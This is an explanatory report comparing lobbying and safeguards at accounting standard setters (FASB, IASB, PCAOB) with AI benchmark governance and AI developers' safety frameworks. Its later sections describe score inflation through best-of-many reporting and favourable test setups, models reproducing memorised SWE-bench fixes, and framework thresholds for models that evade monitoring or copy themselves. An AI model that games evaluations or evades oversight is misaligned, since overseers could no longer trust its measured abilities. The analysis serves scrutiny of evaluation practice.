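Auditors gave more warnings about reliability when more of the board came from investment banks and investment managers. When that group's share of the board was one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies) higher, the score for these warnings was higher by 74% of its average, and a similar score for greater relevance was higher by 73% of its average. Boards with longer-serving members or fewer Democrats also drew more warnings about reliability, but those links disappeared when the researchers considered all the characteristics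 together. A background in auditing made no detectable difference.

These percentages describe small amounts, since 74% of 0.07 is about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The finding also rests on very few people. The board had no members from finance until about the mid-1990s, and by 2007 they made up just under 30%, or two of seven members. Fair-value accounting spread over the same years, so something else that changed then could have produced the same pattern. The result did hold when the researchers removed each member from the data in turn. They could not tell whether these members acted on sincere beliefs or whether a growing finance industry had got its own people appointed, and a rule against outside jobs would not prevent either.

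### The executives' plan and the fight over trustees

Companies that cannot influence a standard setter's sitting members may try to influence who appoints them and how they work. Zeff (2025), in *Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards*, devotes a chapter to preparers' attempts to control the standard setter. One of the boldest attempts began in November 1995, when the foundation asked a subcommittee of the Financial Executives Institute, a group of corporate finance officers, for suggestions.

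The subcommittee of the Financial Executives Institute (1995) replied with ten proposals. It wanted a part-time board of five, each serving a single three-year term. Two seats would go to people from industry, and because a standard would need four votes to pass, those two could block any standard by voting together. An outside committee of up to ten people would approve the board's projects and decide whether to end those that ran late. Board members could talk privately with each other and with outsiders, though they would still vote in public. The board would freeze all its current work while the foundation reorganised it.

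Some of the reasoning was sound. A corporate finance officer who spends five or ten years at the FASB may have no career to resume, while an audit partner can return to a senior post. The board was also slow. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, complained to the trustees the next day that it took "an inordinate amount of time" over important issues (Levitt (1995), in *Remarks by Arthur Levitt*). But a part-time board whose members planned to return to their companies would have repeated the APB's main weakness.

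In *Remarks by Chairman Arthur Levitt*, a speech given the following June, Levitt (1996) likened the plan to "leg irons" and criticised the trustees for not defending the board in public. He blamed the formula that gave most of their seats to groups affected by the FASB's rules. In a letter to the foundation in April, Levitt (1996) had already asked for a majority of trustees with a record of public service and no conflicts of interest, and for the SEC to approve appointments. He said that otherwise the SEC might change its policy of recognising the FASB's standards.

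The trustees refused Levitt's demands. Cook (1996), the foundation's president, replied that they had already rejected the outside agenda committee and would appoint two public trustees to seats that finance chiefs had held. But he argued that the demands, taken together, would give the SEC control of the foundation. Senator Phil Gramm, who had called the FASB's draft standard on stock options stupid in 1993, wrote that he was troubled by proposals that would politicise the foundation (Gramm, 1996).

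Levitt and Cook both had a case, because trustees who depend on companies for nomination, or on the SEC for approval, may choose members to suit them. On 8 July the two agreed on changes to the foundation's composition and three new trustees, according to the SEC Historical Society. An academic account, *Viewing the 1996 FAF restructuring as policy making*, objects that they followed no formal due process, though the FASB must follow one for even a minor accounting rule.

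The board kept its full-time members and control of its own agenda, so the trustees who appoint it protected it from the executives. The trustees probably agreed to more public seats only because Levitt threatened them.

### How many votes it takes

The executives' call for four votes out of five was part of a longer argument about how large a majority the FASB should require. The foundation has changed the FASB's voting rule three times and the board's size twice (SEC Historical Society's *Financial Accounting Standards Board*).

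| Period | Votes needed | Members who could block a standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1977 | 5 of 7 | 3 |
| 1977–1991 | 4 of 7 | 4 |
| 1991–2002 | 5 of 7 | 3 |
| 2002–2008 | 4 of 7 | 4 |
| 2008–2010 | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| Since about 2010 | 4 of 7 | 4 |
| Executives' proposal, 1995 | 4 of 5 | 2 |

The trustees voted for the higher threshold in 1990 to slow down controversial standards, and they reversed the change in 2002 to make the board more efficient, as the Journal of Accountancy (2002) reported. Preparers have supported the higher threshold, and so has a committee of the American Accounting Association, which represents accounting academics. The committee argued for a supermajority when the trustees planned to shrink the board, asking how a majority that cannot convince its own colleagues can expect everyone else to accept the standard.

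A high voting threshold protects whatever accounting rule is already in force. Under the executives' five-vote rule, the FASB could not have issued its 2013 lease draft, which passed by 4 to 3. But the same rule would also have stopped the board from relaxing the treatment of bank losses in 2009, which passed by 3 to 2. The threshold mattered less in the fight over stock options, because the members had agreed unanimously that options were a cost before Congress intervened.

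Control of the agenda can matter as much as votes, because members cannot vote on a project that never starts. In 2008 the trustees gave the chair much more authority (CFO), but by 2013 they had returned agenda decisions to a majority of the board (Accounting Today's *FASB and GASB Become More Democratic*).

### Who pays

Before 2002, about a third of the FASB's budget came from voluntary contributions from audit firms, the accountants' institute and some 1,000 companies, according to CFO magazine. A donor who disliked a draft standard could stop giving. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, replaced the contributions with a compulsory fee on listed companies, based on their market value.

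Dennis Beresford, who had chaired the FASB during the first fight over stock options, warned in 2003 that the levy might free the board from business while making it more dependent on Washington. The SEC "could give them a hard time with their budget", he told CFO magazine. With the levy in place, the board held out against companies and the House of Representatives in 2004, when the SEC supported it, but gave way in 2009, when the SEC did not. This record is consistent with Beresford's warning, although nobody has shown that the SEC used the budget to pressure the board.

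The IASB has no levy of its own. Ho, in *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies’ Use of Global Accounting Standards in US*, reports that the IASB's parent foundation had revenue of £67.6 million in 2024. Contributions made up 61% of that, about £41 million, and the rest came from licensing and other sales. The foundation has struggled to keep contributions steady, and since 2021 it has also had to support a second board, which writes sustainability reporting standards.

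In September 2025 Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, used this weakness to pressure the foundation. Since 2007 the SEC has let foreign companies listed in America report under the IASB's standards without also showing what their figures would be under American rules. Atkins said the SEC might reconsider this unless the IASB got full and stable funding, and warned against using its standards to pursue "political or social agendas". The foundation replied that it funds the two boards separately.

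Requiring the comparison again would cost foreign companies money, but investors would learn something from it. Levitt's 1996 speech gives an example from before the IASB existed. In 1993 Daimler-Benz reported a profit of 168 million marks under German rules and a loss of almost a billion under American ones. Beresford and some analysts want the requirement back whatever happens to the IASB's funding.

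### Open procedures and the goodwill rule

Between 1999 and 2001, the FASB rewrote the rules on mergers. It held open meetings, invited letters and gave written reasons, and it ended up adopting the change to goodwill that bankers and Cisco had suggested.

The fight began over pooling, a method that let merging companies combine their accounts without recording goodwill if the merger met certain conditions. If it didn't, the buyer had to record goodwill and expense it over up to 40 years. By one estimate, AT&T paid between $50 million and $500 million to qualify for pooling when it bought NCR, a computer maker. SEC officials thought companies were abusing the method, and in September 1999 the FASB proposed to abolish it and to cut the maximum period for expensing goodwill to 20 years.

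About 60% of the companies that commented wanted to keep pooling. Both houses of Congress held hearings in 2000. That October several House members introduced a bill to stop the FASB from abolishing pooling until a commission had reported, and 13 senators asked the board to wait.

Ramanna (2007), in *The Implications of Unverifiable Fair-Value Accounting*, identified 43 members of Congress who had pressed the board in these ways and examined the donations they received from political action committees, through which companies and trade groups give to candidates. Supporters of pooling supplied an average of 13.4% of this money, compared with 8.9% for the rest of Congress. After allowing for ideology and committee seats, Ramanna estimated that a member whose share was two standard deviations higher was 29.5% more likely to press the board. The estimate links the political pressure to the companies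 that stood to gain, but it doesn't show that donors bought these positions, because companies tend to give to politicians who already agree with them.

In February 2001 the board still proposed to abolish pooling, but it dropped the yearly goodwill expense and relied on managers' estimates instead. This time about 70% of the companies that commented supported its approach to goodwill, and no member of Congress wrote in. Of the 31 companies that had defended pooling and also commented on the new draft, 18 asked for a simpler test for goodwill losses, close to the one the board adopted. Only eight of the 21 companies that had opposed pooling asked for a simpler test.

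The final test gave managers considerable room for judgment. Suppose a division has $60 million of ordinary net assets and $40 million of goodwill from a takeover, so its value in the accounts is $100 million. It has also developed a product worth $50 million that does not appear in the accounts. If the business it bought becomes worthless, the division is still worth $110 million. Because that exceeds $100 million, the company does not have to test the goodwill, and the $40 million stays on the balance sheet. Ramanna found that companies with more room for such judgments, including those with many large divisions, were more likely to support this kind of test.

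Douglas Skinner, in *Discussion of "The implications of unverifiable fair-value accounting"*, doubted that companies had lobbied for the rule to manipulate their accounts and offered a more benign explanation. Ramanna concedes that some may have disliked the yearly expense, which many considered arbitrary. But that dislike alone would not explain why support was stronger among companies with more discretion. The FASB also wanted to end pooling, and it may have given up the yearly expense to do so.

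Open procedures didn't prevent the concession, but they left letters and drafts that let Ramanna reconstruct it. The board's written reasons were also useful in 1995, when it admitted in them that it had adopted a worse rule on stock options to end a divisive debate. The IASB published no draft of its 2008 change for banks, so researchers have no comment letters to study.

### Lobbying that improved the rules

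Some lobbying has improved standards, as with the treatment of lease renewals. Levitt, who had criticised the FASB when he worked in business, said in 1996 that frank dialogue between the board and companies was healthy.

Two early studies that Ramanna discusses judged the goodwill rule beneficial on balance, because share prices tended to be lower at companies that recorded larger goodwill losses. On this view, managers were using their discretion to give investors accurate information. But the studies did not examine companies that avoided recording a loss. Ramanna cites 189 companies that wrote off no goodwill in 2002 even though their market value fell below their book value that year. *Evidence on the use of unverifiable estimates in required goodwill impairment* (Ramanna and Watts, 2009) tested whether managers used the rule to convey private information, and its evidence did not confirm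 that they did.

In *The Social Value of FASB*, Waymire and Basu ask whether the board's monopoly on setting standards should end. If they are right that the board's knowledge may add little, protecting the board from companies' influence is less valuable than reformers assume. However, a choice of standard setters would let each company pick the rules that make it look best, as the 1971 tax credit law did on a small scale.

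In their 1995 letter, the executives also proposed reviewing each major standard after it takes effect, to keep unnecessary requirements from accumulating. Both boards later adopted this idea in some form. Such a review can correct wrong forecasts, as the lease reviews did for companies' costs. It is weaker as a safeguard because the board judges its own work and opponents get another chance to reopen the standard, as some tried to do over leases.

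### Backing from the regulator

Listed companies follow the FASB's standards because the SEC recognises them. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC must first find that the standard setter can improve financial reporting and protect investors, as NTIA explains. By 2003 the SEC had formally overruled the FASB only once, over oil and gas exploration in the 1970s.

The SEC's position matches the outcome of these fights better than any other safeguard does. The APB lost in 1963 when the SEC accepted both treatments of the tax credit, and the FASB retreated in 1994 on the advice of SEC chairman Levitt. The FASB won in 2004 with the SEC's firm support, and gave way in 2009 after the SEC joined the pressure on it. The goodwill case fits too, since the board won on pooling, which SEC officials had complained about, but conceded on the yearly expense, which they had not.

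But the SEC may have supported the board mainly when the board was likely to win anyway, since the SEC's chairman faces the same Congress and follows the same news as the board. Several things also changed before the board won in 2004. Enron collapsed in late 2001, the trustees lowered the voting threshold in April 2002, and Congress created the levy that summer. Some of the largest audit firms changed sides on expensing stock options, and the SEC kept supporting the board. Nobody can say how much any one safeguard contributed.

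In 2009 the FASB had full-time members without outside jobs, funding from a compulsory levy, public drafts and legal recognition. It still promised Congress a new rule within three weeks, so these safeguards are not enough without a regulator willing to defend the board.

### Political pressure in 2026

Depending on a regulator also carries a risk when the regulator's politics change. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to write auditing standards and to inspect and discipline audit firms, and tied it especially closely to the SEC. The SEC appoints the board's five voting members and approves its budget and rules, so the audit firms don't make those decisions.

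In January 2026 the SEC approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, $37.6 million or 9.4% less than the year before. SEC Chairman Atkins, in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (2026), called it a first step in "refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission". Three new leaders joined the board in February (Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026)). Atkins expects them to take the board "back to basics", and Ho, in *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members*, links this to his wider effort to reduce burdensome rules. A new SEC chairman can evidently change the PCAOB's direction quickly, though a smaller budget does not prove that inspections will be weaker.

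The SEC itself has less protection from presidential control than it used to. Gadinis writes that since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A standard setter that relies on the SEC's support may now need the president's support too.

The SEC has less control over the FASB because the foundation still chooses its members. In August 2026 the foundation named Hillary Salo, the FASB's vice chair and a former KPMG partner, as its next chair, for a term from July 2027 to June 2034 (*Financial Accounting Foundation Names Next Chair of FASB* (2026)). But Atkins has started to press this board too. On 5 May, as the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of four times, he called on the FASB to consider changing its rules so that interim reports could leave out "immaterial information".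 The US Chamber of Commerce supports less frequent reports, while critics expect investors to learn less.

Richard Jones, the FASB's current chair, called it "a fair question" whether the interim requirements should change, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Draws Accounting Board Into Semiannual Reporting Plan* (2026). He may well agree on the merits, since the board had already reorganised those requirements in December 2025. The SEC had found the FASB's 2026 levy fair and reasonable in March, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps FASB Accounting Fees Steady for 2026* (2026), so it has not used the budget as Beresford feared.

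## FrontierMath and other benchmarks that developers paid for or wrote

AI benchmarks have no equivalent of the FASB, and developers have paid for or rewritten some of the best-known ones. A developer can influence its score by choosing the tasks, seeing the answers, setting the test conditions, or choosing which results to publish. A safeguard against one of these may not prevent the others.

### Who could see the FrontierMath problems

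Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its unpublished problems, which can take a specialist hours or days. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding of the benchmark that same day, in a footnote added to its paper.

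Epoch AI explained the terms only after contributors and researchers had raised concerns. According to its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it received shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, but many of them did not know.

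Such nondisclosure was normal at the time. Staufer and colleagues found 17 reports with no information on the choice or payment of evaluators, including OpenAI's reports on its o1 and o3-mini models.

Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI keeps this promise. Even if it does, its researchers could test each experimental version of a model on the problems and keep the changes that raised the score. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this.

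A held-out test gives better protection, but Epoch was still finalising one when it published the terms. OpenAI would receive 50 of the problems without their solutions. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out set.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later provided a direct comparison. It reports that OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark. OpenAI also had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro scored as follows.

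| Problems | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

If the model had benefited from OpenAI's access, it should have scored higher in the middle column. It did in Tiers 1–3, but in Tier 4 it scored much lower. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. This is only mildly reassuring, because the held-out sets are small. With 53 held-out problems, the gap in Tiers 1–3 would have to reach about 15 percentage points to be significant, so a smaller advantage could easily go undetected.

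### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. The two scores could differ for innocent reasons. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have given the model more computing time or used a more powerful scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and organise its work. OpenAI also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The model had changed too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate reasoning test, found the released o3 significantly weaker than the December preview.

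The change in problems probably cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means the December system solved about 45. If all 180 stayed in the larger set and the system had failed all 110 new problems, it would still have scored about 16%. The rest of the gap would have to come from the model, the scaffold or the computing time, which can affect scores a lot. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the smaller o3-mini scored 20% with eight tries at each problem and 32% when it could use a Python tool.

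The figures OpenAI published in December included a lower bound that matched what Epoch later found, according to a news report carried by BusinessGhana. But OpenAI's marketing chart set 25.2% beside the previous record of 2%, and readers could not tell how much of the increase came from the model and how much from the test conditions. Companies valuing stock options used similar discretion when they gave more weight to whichever volatility estimate was lower.

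An independent tester has to make these choices too. In November 2025 Epoch allowed models ten times as much text per problem, because they were increasingly reaching the old limit, and reran only a selection of recent, strong models. The following January it corrected two faulty Tier 4 problems. A grading error on one had denied a point to five model versions, all of them OpenAI's. For the other, Epoch retested only models that had scored above 10%. This was sensible, since weaker models were unlikely to solve the problem, but it meant that only models already near the top could gain.

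### What Epoch changed, and FrontierMath in 2026

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information. Its results pages now include a notice about OpenAI's role, and it lists every donation of $70,000 or more.

Developers still pay for some of Epoch AI's work. Google commissioned a study of one of its models, and Epoch kept editorial control (Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*). xAI paid for a test of Grok 4. The model scored 2% on Tier 4, partly because xAI's servers failed on eight of the 48 problems and Epoch generally counted such failures as wrong answers.

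FrontierMath also had a more basic fault, which was that many of its problems contained errors. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. By May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The new version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12 (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Secrecy probably let the errors last longer, because few outsiders could check the answers. OpenAI was the developer best placed to spot them, which is an argument for giving a developer access.

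OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, but this matters less now that models solve nearly all of it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6% on Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. OpenAI's access cannot explain this score. Epoch had kept 20 Tier 4 problems from OpenAI at the time of GPT-5.4 and has since removed seven problems from the tier. Unless the terms changed, at least 13 of the 41 were still withheld from OpenAI, and Astra failed at most one of those. Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, which has no such access, scored 87.8%.

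Epoch AI's newer benchmarks use questions that nobody has answered, so there are no solutions to leak. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* introduced 14 unsolved problems with a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a foundation. Developers can pay to use the programs that check proposed solutions, but Epoch promises to offer everyone the same terms and not to sell exclusive access. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, also set fixed conditions, giving each of five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem to settle 68 open conjectures. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%.

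Once someone solves one of the Open Problems, Epoch has to remove it from the benchmark, because later models could look up the answer. The benchmark can therefore show that AI has solved a problem of a certain difficulty, but it gives no score for comparing one model with the next.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI took on the job of repairing SWE-bench, a coding benchmark that academics released in 2023. In each task, a model must fix a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. Hidden tests check whether the fix works and whether it breaks anything else.

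OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how some tests in the original SWE-bench rejected correct fixes, many task descriptions were too vague, and some tests could fail because of how the computer was set up. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three engineers to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon quoted their scores on it in most major launches.

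All the faults on OpenAI's list made models look worse than they were. The company was right to remove them. But a test can also be too lenient and pass a fix that only partly works, and OpenAI's account mentions no search for such cases. The filtering may also have made the benchmark easier, if vague descriptions are more common in complicated tasks. Nothing suggests that the filtering favoured OpenAI's models over those of other companies.

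The repair raised the scores OpenAI could advertise. But OpenAI also used these scores in its safety framework, and the repair made the benchmark better at detecting a worrying level of skill, so a company that wanted only to pass its own safety checks would have left the faults in place.

By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that had never seen the answers would therefore be limited to roughly 84%. In one faulty task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

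GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning referred to a feature that was added in a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months, although that rise was not necessarily due to memorization. Models from Anthropic and Google had also been trained on some of the answers. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix, including the line numbers. No developer had privileged access here, because the projects and their fixes had been public all along.

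OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder saw a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. But OpenAI also published evidence against its own models, and anyone can check the tasks it criticised.

OpenAI later withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The top score had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so OpenAI was criticising a benchmark on which models were doing well. This time it also looked for lenient tests, and its engineers identified them as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. SWE-bench Verified draws on the same kind of material and may well have had lenient tests too, but auditing tasks that a model fails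 is a poor way to find them.

### Conditions in the footnotes

Scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable, because developers can leave out different tasks. From o3-mini onward, OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified results on 477 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic used 489 for one model and all 500 for its successors. A model that scores 80% on 477 tasks would score 76% on the full set if it failed the other 23.

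The footnotes to the GPT-6 Astra announcement describe several such differences. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, OpenAI changed two settings "to better match real-world performance" and reported 99.9%. On FrontierCode, a coding test, it instructed Astra to avoid unnecessary test files and follow each project's conventions. OpenAI says it did not optimise this instruction for the test. Even with the instruction, Astra finished slightly behind Claude Fable 5. According to the same footnotes, Anthropic had also modified a benchmark called BenchCAD in three ways and changed both the tasks and the grading of OSWorld, a test of computer use.

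Each change may be reasonable, since customers also use a model with particular instructions and software around it. But the scores appear in one table, and most readers will compare them without reading the footnotes.

### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena ranks models by having users ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model there and withhold the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

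Publishing only the best version's score raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good, because some score higher by luck. Suppose a test has *m* problems and a model solves each with probability *p*. Its score has a standard deviation across runs of σ = √(p(1 − p)/m). The best of *n* equally good versions will score about p + cₙσ on average, where cₙ is the expected value of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of cₙ is 0.85 for three versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. If the true score is 40%, a developer that reports only the best version can expect to publish roughly the following.

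| Versions tested | Best score on 48 problems | Best score on 290 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 46% | 42% |
| 10 | 51% | 44% |
| 27 | 54% | 46% |

On a test as small as FrontierMath's Tier 4, a score could thus rise from 40% to 54% without any improvement in the model. The published score would still come from a real run. The gain is smaller if the versions resemble one another and tend to succeed on the same problems by luck.

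The Arena is a milder case if it scores the chosen version again with fresh votes after release, because the luck in the first score doesn't carry over. The advantage that remains is real, since the version pleases the site's voters more, and a company with 27 tries is more likely to find such a version than a company with one. Large developers also received far more of the Arena's data, so they knew more about what its users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while about 30% went to 83 open-weight models combined.

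Many of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The Arena's operators replied that they invited every developer to submit models, so a company that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. This addresses the complaint about access, but readers still need to know how many versions a company tried.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra is a small example of the same practice. Its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across settings for how long the model thinks. There is little wrong with this where more thinking reliably helps, because the highest setting would usually score best anyway. Counting a problem as solved if any of ten runs solves it is also fair if the score is labeled that way, as Epoch's 38% for GPT-5.4 on Tier 4 was.

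### Which kinds of influence the cases show

| | FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | OpenAI commissioned the problems; mathematicians wrote them | OpenAI selected 500 of 1,699 | Users ask the questions |
| Seeing answers | OpenAI had most solutions | Public, so open to every developer | No fixed answers, but unequal data on users' questions |
| Choosing the test setup | OpenAI ran o3 under its own conditions | Each developer used its own | The site runs the comparisons |
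| Choosing which results appear | OpenAI's headline used its higher figure | Each developer decided what to report | Some companies could withhold scores |

There is only weak evidence that OpenAI's seeing the FrontierMath answers raised a score, although most of the anger was about that. There is much better evidence that scores depend on the setup and on which results a developer publishes. A held-out test guards only against leaked answers. If Epoch had kept every FrontierMath solution to itself in 2024, OpenAI could still have given o3 a stronger scaffold and more computing time, and put the higher of its two figures in the headline.

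## Company safety frameworks revised by the companies they bind

A high score on a test for dangerous capabilities can delay a model's launch, because the developer may have promised to add safeguards first. Developers make these promises in safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards each one requires. The company that writes the framework can also revise it, and it runs most of the tests and interprets the results.

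### From a test result to a duty

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical, which OpenAI was still using in September 2026. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it makes hacking easier to scale up by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets".

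Staff first choose a score that would suggest a model may have crossed the threshold, then run automated tests. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can weigh evidence besides the scores, and it can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that it needs closer study.

Once a model counts as High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must protect it from theft and have safeguards against malicious users before releasing it. Before large-scale internal use, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model itself pursues harmful aims. The panel judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI's executives make the final decision and may accept any remaining risk (Samadi, *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, 2026). A score therefore creates a duty only after several decisions by people whose employer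 wants to release the model.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to reach High in cybersecurity (Fortune (2026)). According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the company had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the High threshold but was treating it as if it had.

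The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the required safeguards against misalignment. If so, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, a California law that since January has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. OpenAI said its tests had found no such ability in this model, and that it had explained its reading of the framework in the system card.

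The framework's wording gives some support to both sides. The column listing the required safeguards includes protection against misalignment and does not mention autonomy. The next column, on the risk itself, describes a model that could evade OpenAI's monitoring as dangerous "in conjunction with" autonomy. OpenAI in effect applied that condition to the safeguards too, which is a possible reading because safeguards exist to deal with risks.

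Another passage makes this reading harder to accept. The entry for long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is rated High in any area, and it lets OpenAI argue there that the model cannot act autonomously. So the framework already let OpenAI make its case without skipping the requirement. OpenAI did tell Nolan that the Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the model's lack of autonomy, so it may have done much of this in substance.

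Some outsiders had read the text more strictly. When OpenAI published it in April 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the Midas Project's case and reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, also saw no ambiguity.

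The two sides also disagreed about the facts. OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI's reading seems strained, and OpenAI published it alongside the model that depended on it. But the strict reading would give companies a reason to wait for proof before rating a model High, because even a cautious rating would bring the full set of duties. OpenAI had rated this model High without being sure. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

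### What the companies changed

The table lists the main revisions, with the release that each old text could have affected.

| Date | Developer | Old text | New text | Direction | Release at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic | A model able to copy itself and survive online needs stronger safeguards | Such a model needs more testing | Loosened | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later |
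| Mar 2025 | Anthropic | Define tests for the next safety level before building models at this one | Review all thresholds when safeguards go up a level | Loosened | Claude Opus 4, seven weeks later |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Rate models for persuasion | No rating for persuasion | Loosened | o3, the next day |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Little on misalignment | Safeguards against it for some internal use | Tightened | None |
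| May 2025 | Anthropic | Guard models against theft by most insiders | Sophisticated insiders exempt | Loosened | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
| Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind | No threshold for manipulation | Threshold for harmful manipulation | Tightened | None |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Firm promises to delay only in certain competitive situations; regular risk reports | Loosened, with more disclosure | Models after Claude Opus 4.6 |
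| Jul 2026 | Anthropic | Unclear whether AI progress must speed up overall | It must | Clarified and narrowed | Models later in 2026 |

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. When it revised the policy in 2024, it published a list of its own lapses, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Few companies volunteer such a list. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced the autonomy tasks that the policy specified. Some tests had also left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. The missing techniques matter much more than the three-day delay, because extra attempts alone can raise a score a lot. The revised policy allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three and let staff choose their methods.

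Anthropic widened its insider exemption in May 2025, just before it first applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, to Claude Opus 4. The exemption had previously covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued that biological attacks were more likely to come from users who got around a model's safeguards than from the few employees able to steal the model. The argument is reasonable, but it did not depend on anything Anthropic learned that week.

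Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when it dropped the general promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, it had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* judges the new risk reports valuable for transparency, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

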